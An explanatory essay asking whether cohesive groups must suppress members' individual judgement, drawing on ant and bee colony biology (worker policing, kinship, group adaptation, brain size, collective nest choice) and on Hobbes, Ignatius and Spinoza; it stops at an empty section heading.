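# Superorganisms and individual judgement: must a cohesive group stop its members thinking for themselves?

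## What a superorganism is and what its members might give up

A superorganism is a group of organisms so integrated that it works as a single organism. Colonies of ants, honeybees and termites are the standard examples. The word began in sociology, biologists then applied it to insects, and some psychologists now apply it to armies, companies and sports teams. Applying it to people raises an old question in political thought about whether a large number of them can act as one body while each goes on thinking independently.

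A raid by African driver ants shows how far such unity can go. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson describe one in *The Superorganism*, which VPM excerpted in 2008. Several million workers leave an underground nest and spread over about 70 metres, first as a sheet and then in the shape of a tree, with its trunk at the nest and its crown an advancing front about as wide as a small house. The front moves at 20 metres an hour, and the ants kill the insects in its path and any snake too slow to escape. No ant leads the raid; those at the front move forward a little, then turn back into the mass while others run past them. After a few hours the whole column returns to the nest.

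### What the words mean

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), argued that a colony like this is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed to feeding itself, reproducing, and protecting itself and its young from the surroundings. An ant colony does all of this. Its queen and the winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and its sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of the body. A colony can also repair itself. If a young colony loses its workers, a queen with enough fat in reserve will rear another brood. If a colony loses its queen, a worker will often develop ovaries and begin to lay, though her unfertilised eggs cannot produce new workers or queens.

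Later experiments fit Wheeler's picture. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) imitated predator attacks by removing ants from colonies searching for a new home. The colonies evacuated the nest when they lost ants from inside it, but retreated into the nest when they lost ants from the edge of the area they were exploring. Similarly, an animal might flee if bitten on the body but pull back an outstretched limb if bitten there.

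Biologists partly understand how a colony manages this without a ruler. In some species of the ant *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a pheromone, a chemical signal that keeps larvae from developing into soldiers. When there are too many soldiers, the signal is strong and more larvae become ordinary workers. When there are too few, it weakens, and the balance returns over a few generations without any ant keeping count. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, use this example to explain self-organisation, the view that such local feedback explains the order in the whole colony. They doubt that it explains everything. In honeybees they find a further layer of control that regulates the local loops, which they attribute to the colony's organisation rather than to a governing bee.

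Biologists disagree about which colonies are superorganisms. Most start from eusociality, a form of group life in which adults of at least two generations live together, members care for young that are not their own, and some members breed while others mostly or entirely do not. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, trace the resulting confusion over the term. Hölldobler and Wilson's book defines "superorganism" in a broad sense that covers every eusocial insect colony and a strict sense that covers only advanced colonies where conflict over breeding has diminished. Wilson preferred the broad sense and Hölldobler the strict one. Boomsma and Gawne reject both in favour of Wheeler's older test, under which a colony is a superorganism if its queens and workers are physically different castes. They find no lineage that has reverted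 after its workers became a separate caste that stays unmated for life.

The choice of definition matters for any argument from insects to people. Low conflict is part of the strict definition of "superorganism", so the claim that superorganisms have little conflict is true by definition. On Wheeler's definition, a colony can be a superorganism and still have a good deal of conflict, and Boomsma and Gawne give examples from honeybees. A worker that emerges while the colony is replacing its queen will nurse a sister's offspring instead of her mother's. Her genetic stake in the brood is half what it would have been, and she develops selfish traits that do not serve the colony. None of these definitions, strict or broad, includes anything about whether the members form their own conclusions.

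Cohesion is an easier term to use for human groups. It means the degree to which members stay in a group and act together for its ends. Wheeler came close to this idea when he wrote that a colony behaves as a "unitary whole" and resists dissolution. Members of a cohesive group may still quarrel or dislike one another. The evolutionary biologist David Queller rates groups separately on cooperation and conflict, so a society can have plenty of both.

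In *Contingent Superorganism*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that people can serve their group as fully as ants do, but only for a time and under special conditions, above all a struggle with another group. Kesebir (2012), in *The superorganism account of human sociality*, also describes this capacity as partial and flexible. For Haidt, a superorganism forms when members can no longer free-ride, or prosper at the others' expense, and so live or die together. This condition does not require them to stop thinking for themselves.

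Individual judgement is a member's own conclusion, from that member's own evidence and reasons, about what is true or what to do. Individual rationality is a wider standard. It requires consistent beliefs and preferences that respond to evidence, and choices that serve the chooser's aims. A sailor who doesn't know a harbour and steers wherever the local pilot points is rational, although he has formed no view of his own about the channel. So members of a group can defer a great deal without being irrational, provided they have good grounds for deferring and would notice if whoever they defer to were unreliable.

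### Four things a group can reduce

Talk of members "giving themselves up" to a group runs together several different losses.

A group can reduce conflicts of interest by removing a member's reason or opportunity to gain at the group's expense. Evolution has done this to many insect workers by changing their anatomy. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023) describes the degeneration or loss of ovaries and sperm-storage organs as widespread in ants, honeybees and stingless bees. A worker that cannot breed has little to gain by competing with the queen, but she can still assess a food source or a threat as well as before. Where workers can still lay eggs, other workers may police them.

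A group can also reduce judgement itself, by preventing members from forming their own conclusions or distorting how they form them. The plainest statements of this as an ideal come from religious obedience. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, told a subordinate in a letter of 1542 that obedience "seeks to be blind", and gave the phrase two meanings. In the first, the inferior surrenders his own understanding, where no sin is in question, and does what he is told. In the second, an inferior who sees reasons against an order humbly lays them before his superior. He gives up his judgement on the matter only in the first case, because in the second he still judges the order and gives up only the freedom to act on that judgement without permission.

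That freedom is a third thing a group can take away, and a honeybee swarm does something similar when it needs a new nest. Scouts search the area and advertise the sites they find with the waggle dance, which signals a site's location. *The neglected bee trees*, a study of wild colonies in European beech forests, describes how other bees may inspect a site themselves and join the dancing only if they find it suitable. No scout can move the swarm on her own opinion, because the colony decides only when the bees committed to one site reach a quorum. The example is imperfect because a scout may also give a "stop signal" to a rival. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a bee that receives several of these becomes uncommitted again. If that describes her own state and not just her dancing, the signals affect her judgement too.

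Finally, a group's members may come to have less mental capacity, so that they could not reach certain conclusions even if nobody interfered. Canciani and colleagues report that as insect colonies grow more complex, each insect in them becomes simpler. Much of that simplification is in their bodies and ability to reproduce, so a claim about brains needs separate evidence. Reduced capacity would still differ from obedience, because a Jesuit who has surrendered his understanding can use it again, while an ant with a simpler nervous system cannot recover an ability it never had.

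### Hobbes on bees and sovereigns

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives an early and still forceful version of the claim that people must give up their own judgement to be united. He explains why people need a government strong enough to frighten them, then considers a counterexample. He admits that bees and ants live together peacefully with no direction except their own "particular judgments and appetites", and asks why people cannot do the same.

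He gives six answers. People, unlike bees, compete for honour and dignity. Among bees the common good is the same as the private good, whereas a man enjoys only what sets him above others. Bees lack reason and so find no fault with how their common business is run, while a great many men think themselves wiser and better able to govern than the rest, and pull the state in different directions until it falls into civil war. Men can use words to make good look evil and stir up discontent. Animals take no offence so long as they are comfortable, but man is most troublesome when he is at ease, because then he loves to show off his wisdom. Finally, bees agree by nature, while men agree by covenant and need a common power to make their agreement last.

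Only part of this concerns judgement. The rivalry for honour and the gap between private and common good are conflicts of interest, and they would trouble even a society whose members agreed on every question of fact. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hobbes gives an argument that isolates judgement. He imagines a multitude facing a common enemy, so everybody wants the same thing on this point at least. He says they will still fail if they are "distracted in opinions concerning the best use and application of their strength", because they get in each other's way and a much smaller force that agrees can beat them.

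Hobbes's remedy is that everyone confer all their power on one man or one assembly, and "submit their wills, everyone to his will, and their judgments, to his judgment". He thinks this arrangement must last, because people who accept a single direction for only one battle or one war split up once their interests diverge again. Haidt's short-lived superorganisms would therefore not have satisfied him.

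It isn't obvious how much submitting one's judgement involves. Taken literally, it means the subject stops having a contrary opinion. On a milder reading, the subject acts on the sovereign's decision as final but may privately think it foolish. The covenant that Hobbes writes out supports the milder reading, because each person in it gives up the "right of governing myself", and one can give up a right and keep an opinion. The sovereign also rules mainly by fear, which is better at stopping a rebellion than at persuading the rebel he was mistaken.

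Hobbes was also wrong about the bees. He says they have no speech for telling one another what they think would serve the common good, but the waggle dance comes quite close to that. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* explains that a scout dances more intensely the better she rates a site. A bee's private good does not always coincide with the colony's either, as the workers that emerge during a change of queen show. So honeybees have some conflict of interest, some private information and a means of campaigning, and they manage without a sovereign. Hobbes's contrast between bees and people, if it survives, has to rest mainly on the human habit of finding fault with the government and wanting to replace it.

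### The argument in premises

Without the bees and the monarch, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A group acts as one only if its members' actions fit together.
2. Members who reason for themselves often reach different conclusions about what to do.
3. If they act on those different conclusions, their actions no longer fit together.
4. So the group must curb either its members' judgement or their freedom to act on it alone.

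The steps are plausible, with some qualifications. Actions can fit together without being alike, as when the driver ants at the front turn back while others run forward. Disagreement does damage only where one member's action depends on another's, so a group can tolerate any amount of it on other matters. The conclusion also omits the possibility of members resolving a disagreement by pooling their evidence, which sometimes leads them to agree, each for reasons they accept. That curbs nobody's judgement, since nothing has prevented or distorted it. The argument therefore applies to disagreements that remain after discussion or that members have no time to discuss, and a large group will have many of these.

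Even if we grant all that, the argument does not show that a cohesive group must stop its members thinking for themselves. The premises rule out only members who both reach different conclusions and act on them, so a group can prevent either the disagreement or the action. To show that it must prevent the disagreement, one has to add that curbing action alone won't work, because people who have concluded that the group is making a mistake cannot reliably hold back from doing something about it. Hobbes seems to believe this, since he writes that men who think themselves wiser "strive to reform and innovate".

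Ignatius also came to demand more than outward compliance. In his long letter on obedience of 1553, which *Ignatius on Obedience* reproduces with an introduction, he insists that a Jesuit should conform his will and understanding to those of his superior. He wrote it while the order's Portuguese province was split between supporters and opponents of its former head, and about thirty men left during that period. This is decent evidence that an experienced leader thought controlling conduct was not enough to hold a group together, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

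The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza took the opposite view. In the preface to *A Theologico-Political Treatise* (1670), he sets out to show that a state can grant freedom of judgement without harming public peace, and that peace is insecure without this freedom. In *The Chief Works of Benedict de Spinoza*, the heading of chapter 20 allows the citizens of a free state to hold and voice whatever opinions they please, but it does not extend to doing whatever they like. If Spinoza is right, a government that tries to curb judgement loses some of the cohesion it wanted.

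Hobbes and Spinoza disagree here on a factual question, which is how people behave when they think their group is wrong but are not allowed to act on that belief. The answer could easily depend on how visible members' actions are, how much the group asks of them, and whether they expect another chance to get their way.

### Required, cheaper or a by-product

The claim that cohesion goes with a loss of individual judgement comes in three strengths, and people slide between them.

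The strongest claim is that a group can only be cohesive if its members lose their individual judgement. It covers every cohesive group, so one clear case of a large group that stays together and acts together while its members keep their own judgement would refute it.

A more modest claim is that a group is easier to hold together when its members give up their own judgement. A commander can keep a doubting soldier to the plan by watching him and threatening punishment, but a soldier without doubts doesn't need watching. One cohesive group whose members think for themselves wouldn't refute this claim, because that group may take more effort to hold together. A full comparison must also include what a group fails to learn when nobody questions an order. The Jesuit who brings his superior a list of drawbacks is a nuisance, but he may be the only person who has noticed them.

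The loss of judgement may also be a by-product of cohesion. A group might hold together for an unrelated reason, such as kinship or a common enemy, and its members might then gradually stop checking what they hear from one another. In that case, losing judgement did not create the unity, and restoring it would not necessarily destroy the unity.

Finding that tightly knit groups contain few independent thinkers would fit all three claims equally well, so the order of events matters. Biologists have faced the same difficulty with conflict. Advanced insect colonies have little conflict compared with simpler ones, but Boomsma and Gawne conclude that colonies did not need to reduce conflict to become superorganisms, and that the reduction came later, as superorganisms became more elaborate.

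## Policing and simpler workers in insect colonies

A honeybee worker does not normally mate, but she has working ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She could raise sons instead of helping with the queen's brood, but hardly any workers succeed. According to lecture slides from the University of Sussex, the biologist P. K. Visscher measured this in 1989. He used a recessive gene for pale body colour to set up colonies in which all the queen's sons were pale, while half of any workers' sons had the normal colour. He examined thousands of males and estimated that workers had produced about one in a thousand.

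Workers give up nearly all their chances to breed. Some biologists think that workers in the most complex colonies have also lost mental capacity, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Why workers eat each other's eggs

The explanation starts with relatedness, here the share of a worker's genes that another bee is expected to carry through common descent. In bees, ants and wasps, relatedness depends on an unusual way of determining sex. A female develops from a fertilised egg and has two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. A male develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set, from his mother.

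A worker's son carries half of her genes, so she is related to him by 1/2. Half of her genes came from the queen, and each of those has an even chance of also being in her brother, because he inherits half of the queen's genes. She is therefore related to her brother by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A worker's relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. Two workers with the same father both inherit his entire single set of chromosomes, which makes up half of each worker's genes. They also share, on average, half of the genes they got from the queen, so their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Two workers with different fathers share only the queen's part, so their relatedness is 1/4.

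If the queen mated with k males and each fathered an equal share of the workers, two workers picked at random have the same father with probability 1/k, so average relatedness between workers is 1/4 + 1/(2k). A worker's son carries half of her genes, so her fellow workers are related to him by 1/8 + 1/(4k) on average.

| Queen's mates (k) | Fellow worker | Fellow worker's son | Brother | Own son |
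|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the queen mated once, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to her brothers, and her genes lose out if she destroys another worker's egg so that a brother can take its place. At two mates it makes no difference. Above two, 1/(4k) is smaller than 1/8, and she gains whenever a brother replaces a nephew. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so the gain there is large. (Some biologists use figures twice as high for males, 1 for a son and 0.5 for a brother, but the ranking is the same.)

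However many mates the queen had, each worker is still most closely related to her own sons. Her genes would spread most if her own eggs survived and no other worker's did. But thousands of workers are in the same position and can eat each other's eggs, so almost no worker's egg survives. This can evolve without any bee calculating anything, because workers that tended to eat other workers' eggs left more copies of the genes that cause the tendency.

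Ratnieks and Wenseleers recount in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that biologists predicted worker policing before they observed it. Christopher Starr suggested in 1984 that workers should inhibit one another's breeding when the queen has several mates, and Francis Ratnieks worked out a full genetic model in 1988. A year later Ratnieks and a colleague found that honeybee workers do police one another, by selectively killing eggs that other workers have laid. When Ratnieks and Wenseleers wrote, biologists did not yet know how workers tell the eggs apart, though some rebel workers seem to get their eggs past the others by imitating the chemistry of the queen's eggs.

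Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject the rival explanation that bees remove worker-laid eggs only because many of them would never hatch. They point out that honeybees don't remove dead eggs laid by a queen, and that colonies that have lost their queen rear large batches of workers' sons, so worker-laid eggs are generally viable.

A more serious difficulty for the kinship theory is that workers police in some species whose queens usually mate only once, such as the European hornet. An analysis of 50 species of ants, bees and wasps found that relatedness had no effect on whether a colony's males were sons of the queen or of workers. A later, larger analysis did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of adult males in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14 per cent in species where the reverse is true. Ratnieks and Wenseleers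 accept that much of the variation remains unexplained and that policing can have other benefits. For instance, it may push egg-laying workers back to work, and in some species the workers that police also lay eggs.

### How much altruism is enforced

Close kinship might by itself persuade most workers to leave breeding to the queen, in which case policing would be a minor addition. Ratnieks and Wenseleers test this by calculating how many workers would lay eggs if none of them interfered. They assume that a worker who lays does no other work. When e workers lay and w do not, one more layer gets about a 1/e share of the colony's males but costs the colony about 1/w of its output. Laying pays her, genetically, as long as

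(1/e)(r_son − r_male) > (1/w)(r_sister + r_male)

where the three terms are her relatedness to her own sons, to the average male the colony rears, and to the young queens it rears. As more workers lay, the left side shrinks and the right side grows until the two are equal. In a large colony nearly all the males would by then be workers' sons. Under those conditions a male's genetic value relative to a female's doubles, so a son counts as 1, while a sister and an average male both count as r, the average relatedness between workers. The share of workers laying eggs settles at (1 − r)/(1 + r).

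If a queen mates once, the relatedness between her workers (r) is 0.75, and 14 per cent of them should lay eggs. The expected share rises to 33 per cent with two mates and 54 per cent with ten. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of workers lay eggs. Relatedness among honeybee workers is far too low to explain so small a share.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) then compared the ten species for which they had suitable data, the honeybee and nine wasps from the family that includes hornets and yellowjackets. Dissections had shown what percentage of workers in each species had active ovaries. They looked at how this percentage varied with the average relatedness between workers and with the effectiveness of policing, which they defined by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's.

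Where policing was more effective, fewer workers tried to breed, and the correlation was very strong (R = −0.94). In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, policing was 41 per cent effective and 32 per cent of workers had active ovaries. In the common wasp, policing was completely effective and 1 per cent of workers had active ovaries. More workers bred in species whose workers were closer kin (R = 0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if the altruism were voluntary. Policing theory predicts this, since workers gain more from policing one another when they are less closely related. Both results held after a correction for the species' shared ancestry.

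The correlation alone would be modest support, because it rests on only ten species, nine of them from one family. Evidence from colonies without a queen strengthens the case. Policing stops in these colonies, and fewer workers lay eggs where kinship is closer (R = −0.79), as expected if kinship promotes restraint once coercion is gone. About 36 per cent of honeybee workers in queenless colonies have active ovaries, compared with 0.07 per cent when a queen is present. The comparison is imperfect because workers without a queen also have no new siblings to raise. The share also doesn't rise in every species. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, it is about 12 per cent with or without a queen.

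Honeybee workers feed most female larvae too little for them to become queens. The same sort of calculation predicts that about half would become queens if larvae could choose, but only about one in ten thousand does. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical sealed cells, so workers cannot control a larva's future by limiting her food. Up to 20 per cent of the females become queens, which is close to what the theory predicts for uncoerced larvae. The colony needs one or two queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

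Some insects evade the controls. Female stingless bees in worker-sized cells occasionally develop into dwarf queens, and some of these later head colonies. Workers of the Asian dwarf honeybee lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who eats their eggs. A colony can therefore be orderly even when its members' genetic interests differ, because selfishness rarely works.

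Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, argue that policing can both suppress a selfish act directly and remove the incentive to attempt it. When nearly every worker-laid egg is eaten, a worker who lays gives up time she could have spent on other work and gains almost nothing, so over many generations selection produces workers that don't try to lay.

Policing therefore curbs the workers' interests but has no obvious effect on their judgement. A bee whose egg has been eaten can still scout for flowers or a new nest site and report what she finds. Controlling the diet of larvae is a less clear case, because diet shapes the adult's whole body and might affect her abilities. The known purpose of this control, though, is to limit the number of queens.

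Ratnieks and Wenseleers think colonies would still function without coercion, since kinship is enough to make most workers altruistic. Colonies would be less efficient, though, because they would produce more eggs than they could rear and egg-laying workers would lose time fighting each other. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also find little evidence that coercion mattered when insect societies first evolved. Kinship seems to have brought the families together, and much of the policing came later.

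### When a colony counts as one agent

Biologists often speak of a colony as if it had a goal, such as producing as many new colonies as it can. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), asked when natural selection justifies this way of speaking. Their starting point is the Price equation, which divides the expected change in a gene's frequency into two parts:

change = cov(w_group, p_group) + average of cov(w_member, p_member) within groups

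Here p is the frequency of the gene, w is expected reproductive success, and cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The term before the plus sign is selection between groups, which is positive if groups with more of the gene leave more offspring. The term after it is selection within groups, which is positive if members with more of the gene leave more offspring than their groupmates.

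Gardner and Grafen call a group a superorganism if selection shapes its features as though the whole group were trying to maximise its reproductive success. To make "as though" precise, they set out six correspondences between selection and optimisation. One is that when every group is doing as well as it can, no gene's frequency is expected to change. Another is that when all groups fall equally short of the best, at least one rare new variant should be able to spread. Conversely, the last is that if nothing is changing and no new variant could spread, every group must be at its best.

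All six hold for a group of clones, because its members are genetically identical and so there is no selection within the group. Four of the six hold when members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success, as they would under perfect policing. There is again no selection within the group, but a better kind of group might need a particular combination of genotypes, and rare variants may never end up together in that combination. When members differ in both genes and expected success, none of the six is guaranteed.

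The condition is therefore the absence of selection within the group, and Gardner and Grafen admit that no real species will meet it perfectly. They suggest using the idea where such selection is negligible, and consider honeybees a good candidate because policing suppresses nearly all competition.

Two consequences bear on the earlier dispute about definitions. First, sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clonal group qualifies even if every member breeds, while sterile workers can still be in conflict with their queen over how many males and females to rear. Second, policing cannot be an adaptation of the superorganism, because there is no superorganism until something has ended competition within the group. Policing has to evolve because it benefits the workers who do it, or their genes.

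The 2009 model counted all members as interchangeable, although the division between queens and workers led Wheeler to call an ant colony an organism. Twyman and Gardner (2026) add these two classes in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*. In their model, each colony has one queen, who breeds, and N workers, who pass no genes directly to the next generation. This assumption rules out selection within the colony, so the change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between a colony's success and its queen's genes.

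Twyman and Gardner then vary whose genes determine the colony's traits and behaviour. If the queen's genes determine everything, all six correspondences hold and the workers are in effect an extension of her body. They include this case for its logic and do not consider it realistic. If the workers' genes determine everything, alone or jointly with the queen's, all six still hold, but the workers' contribution can evolve only if they are related to the queen, though any relatedness above zero is enough. If they were unrelated, a gene that made workers build a better nest would help a queen who did not carry it, so it would never spread.

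That result changes the role of kinship. Biologists now widely accept that fully committed worker castes arose only in lineages whose queens mated once, so that workers were as closely related as possible. According to Twyman and Gardner, selection could then continue to act on the colony as a unit even if relatedness fell a long way. Queens were then free to mate with many males if this benefited them, for example by providing enough sperm to produce a larger workforce.

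The model's assumptions are still demanding. If workers lay eggs, or if several queens breed in one colony, selection within the colony returns and all six correspondences fail. Twyman and Gardner say that complete monopoly of reproduction by one queen is rare and known only from some ants and stingless bees. Honeybees, in which one male in a thousand is a worker's son, would not strictly meet this condition but would come close enough for practical purposes.

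A 2007 model by Reeve and Hölldobler, whose abstract is quoted in Khan's blog post *Group selection & the bugs*, places colonies on a "superorganism continuum" instead of setting a threshold. In the model, each member divides its energy between competing with other colonies and competing with nestmates, and the share that goes to the colony rises with kinship and with the number of rival colonies nearby. Gardner and Grafen object that this confuses how strongly selection acts on groups with whether groups have adaptations of their own. A later reply, *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, re-examines their conditions and distinguishes two ways of understanding the links between selection and optimisation. The continuum seems the more natural picture of cohesion, which comes in degrees, but a strict condition is more useful for deciding whether a colony can properly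 be said to have a goal.

On either view, what matters is how genes and reproductive success are distributed among the members, not how the members make decisions. A colony of workers that follow a few fixed rules and a colony of workers that compare options and reconsider could meet Gardner and Grafen's condition equally well.

### The case for simpler workers

Workers might nevertheless become less capable as their colonies become more capable. Anderson and McShea (2001), in *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies*, reviewed features that tend to accompany social complexity in insects, such as large colonies and physical differences between workers, and proposed that individuals are simpler in more complex societies. McShea (2002), in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, tested the same idea on cells. He counted the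 kinds of parts inside them and found fewer in the cells of animals and land plants than in free-living single cells.

He suggests that cells in a body lose parts because this saves resources. A free-living cell has to feed, move and defend itself. Once a body does these things for it, the parts it used for them take up resources without bringing any benefit, and selection tends to remove them. If insect workers become simpler for the same reason, their equipment for a job dwindles because the colony has taken the job over, not because workers had to be disabled to hold the colony together.

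Colonies can do complicated things even when each worker follows simple rules. In *Complexity of Environment and Parsimony of Decision Rules in Insect Societies*, Detrain and Deneubourg (2002) explain how an ant colony forages differently for different prey although its workers keep to the same rule, which depends on whether an ant can retrieve what she has found. But following a simple rule is poor evidence that an animal is simple, since people also follow one when they queue. To show that workers have lost capacity, researchers need to examine their bodies and brains.

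The best recent evidence about workers' bodies concerns the cuticle, the insect's external skeleton, which takes a lot of nitrogen to build. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) measured it in three-dimensional X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species. Among ant workers, it ranged from 6.6 to 35 per cent of body volume. In an analysis of 325 species, workers in larger colonies had less cuticle for their size, and colony size explained more of the variation than diet, climate or where the ants forage. Army ants and leaf-cutters, whose colonies contain millions of ants and whose workers are still reasonably well armoured, also follow the trend when compared with their closer relatives.

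Although each worker took fewer resources to make, larger colonies tended to have larger workers. Matte and colleagues had expected that large colonies might save resources by making tiny ones. Causal models in which thinner cuticle led to larger colonies did slightly better than models in which colony size came first, but they think the two probably reinforce each other. A colony that uses fewer resources on each worker can raise more of them, and a worker in a large colony has less need of a thick cuticle.

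This supports the idea that colonies use fewer resources to make each worker, but it doesn't directly support the idea that those workers are less intelligent. Matte and colleagues point out that nitrogen saved on cuticle could go into muscles and brains as well as additional workers, and they leave brain size to later research.

Specialisation can also look like simplification. The University of Oulu's *Larger ant colonies drive the evolution of worker castes* summarises research on 794 ant species, which found that group size determines whether a division of labour evolves. A soldier with enormous jaws may be very bad at nursing larvae, so she can do fewer kinds of work than a worker in a small colony with no division of labour. This narrower range is weak evidence of how well she perceives or learns what her own job requires.

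### Smaller brains

Wasps provide the most direct test, because the family includes both solitary and social species. In *Distributed cognition and social brains*, O'Donnell and colleagues (2015) compared the mushroom bodies of 29 wasp species. These brain regions combine information from the senses and are important for learning and memory. They were relatively smaller in social species than in solitary ones. The researchers suggest that a wasp in a colony can rely on communication for some of what a solitary wasp must work out alone.

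Among the social species, mushroom bodies were no smaller in those with larger colonies or more distinct queens and workers. If holding a colony together required duller members, mushroom bodies should have kept shrinking as colonies became larger and more integrated. The data fit the idea that living in a group at all lets insects manage with less brain tissue, though a weak trend could easily go undetected in 29 species.

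Weaver ants live in large, complex colonies and sew leaves together into nests. Their workers have larger brains, with proportionally larger mushroom bodies, than those of *Formica subsericea*, an ant with a simpler social life, although the weaver ants' brain tissue seems to use less energy. Two species cannot establish a general pattern, but they show that a complex colony can have workers with well-developed brains. Where brains have shrunk, saving energy is a sufficient explanation, and nothing in the evidence suggests that colonies would have broken up if their workers had stayed cleverer.

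In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to people. They analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains, after growing for most of two million years, began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. Using ants as a model, they suggested that as societies grew, people could store knowledge outside their own heads and leave more decisions to the group, so each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy.

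In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decline. More than half the skulls came from roughly the last hundred years and comparatively few from the period of the supposed change, which makes it very hard to date a drop to 3,000 years ago. They concluded that brain size had been stable for far longer than that. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that human brains have shrunk and that the open questions are when and why.

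The claim is still too uncertain to support any conclusion about what large societies do to their members. Even if the original date were correct, it would not support the view that unity requires weaker minds. Egypt and Mesopotamia had kings, armies and tax collectors some 2,000 years before that date, so people with full-sized brains had already built large states.

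## Groups that decide well when their members do not

An insect colony can sometimes choose better than any of its workers could alone, whether or not those workers have lost mental capacity. Much of the evidence comes from *Temnothorax*, a genus of small ants that live in rock crevices, hollow acorns and rotten twigs. These homes are fragile, so the ants often have to find a new one. A colony of about a hundred workers is small enough for biologists to mark every ant and give the colony the same choice twice.

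People draw very different conclusions from such evidence. The most cautious is that a group can choose well even if its members are not rational. A much stronger one is that members must not be rational, because better reasoners would make a worse group. Only this conclusion would give a group a reason to damage its members' judgement. Others conclude that members must stay independent, each reaching a view before learning what the rest think, which would be a reason for the group to protect their judgement.

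### How a colony chooses a nest

When something damages the nest, about a quarter of the workers go out as scouts, according to Tyler and Sasaki. Scouts inspect the cavities they find and prefer dark ones with narrow entrances. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they then recruit nestmates. If the site is good enough, the scout goes home and leads a single nestmate to it, a slow procedure called a tandem run. The nestmate inspects the site for herself and, if she also accepts it, may go back to fetch another. Ants recruit at a higher rate for a better site, so the number of ants inside it grows faster.

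Each scout also responds to how many ants are already in the new site. Once the number passes a threshold, or quorum, she stops leading nestmates there and starts carrying them, along with the eggs and larvae. Carrying is much faster than leading, and it commits the colony to the site. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports that an ant seems to need about two minutes inside a site to tell whether there is a quorum, and that the threshold can change with the urgency of the move.

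This procedure compares sites without any ant having to do so, as an invented example shows. Suppose one ant finds a good site at the same moment as another finds a poor one. Supporters double every 10 minutes at the good site and every 15 minutes at the poor one, and the quorum is 16. The good site reaches the quorum after four doublings, or 40 minutes, when the poor site has only about six ants. But with a head start of more than 20 minutes, the poor site would have reached the quorum first.

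### What lone ants get wrong

A rational chooser who prefers one nest to another should not reverse that preference because a third nest, worse than both, becomes available. People often make such reversals, and *Ants are just as clever (and stupid) as people* (2014) gives the example of shops that put out unattractive products to make the one they want to sell look like a better deal. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, an inferior third source of nectar can also sway honeybees and hummingbirds between two that they had found equally tempting.

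An ant might have to choose between a dark nest with a wide entrance and a bright nest with a narrow one. Ants prefer dark nests and narrow entrances, so neither is better in every respect. A decoy could be a third nest that is as dark as the first but has an even wider entrance. It is plainly worse than the first nest but not plainly worse than the second, so an ant that judges sites by comparing them may rate the first more highly once the decoy is present.

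In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated *Temnothorax* ants and whole colonies a difficult choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. The isolated ants changed their preference between the two nests depending on their experience of the decoy, while the colonies kept the same preference whether or not the decoy was present.

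Sasaki and Pratt suggest that a colony avoids being misled by a decoy by spreading the decision over many ants, so that no ant makes all of it. An ant that has seen only one site can't misjudge it by comparing it with a decoy. Averaging can't explain the result, because if a decoy pushes every ant's preference in the same direction, a majority vote among those ants will repeat the mistake.

Dividing the work also protects a colony from having too many options to compare. ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'* describes a 2012 experiment in which Pratt and Sasaki offered lone ants and colonies either two nests or eight, half of which were unsuitable. Lone ants usually chose the better of two. With eight, according to Science News, they chose a good nest 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Colonies did equally well with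 two nests and with eight, and each ant visited only one or two of them.

These comparisons are a little unfair to individual ants, because a *Temnothorax* worker rarely has to choose a nest by herself. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, point out that workers did not evolve to live alone. They also reject the suggestion that workers have lost the ability to compare sites through living in colonies. In their experiment, lone ants took longer to settle when they had two nests to choose from instead of one, which suggests that they remembered both and compared them. This ability may still be useful when a colony has split between two sites and needs to reunite.

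### Doors, thresholds and sugar

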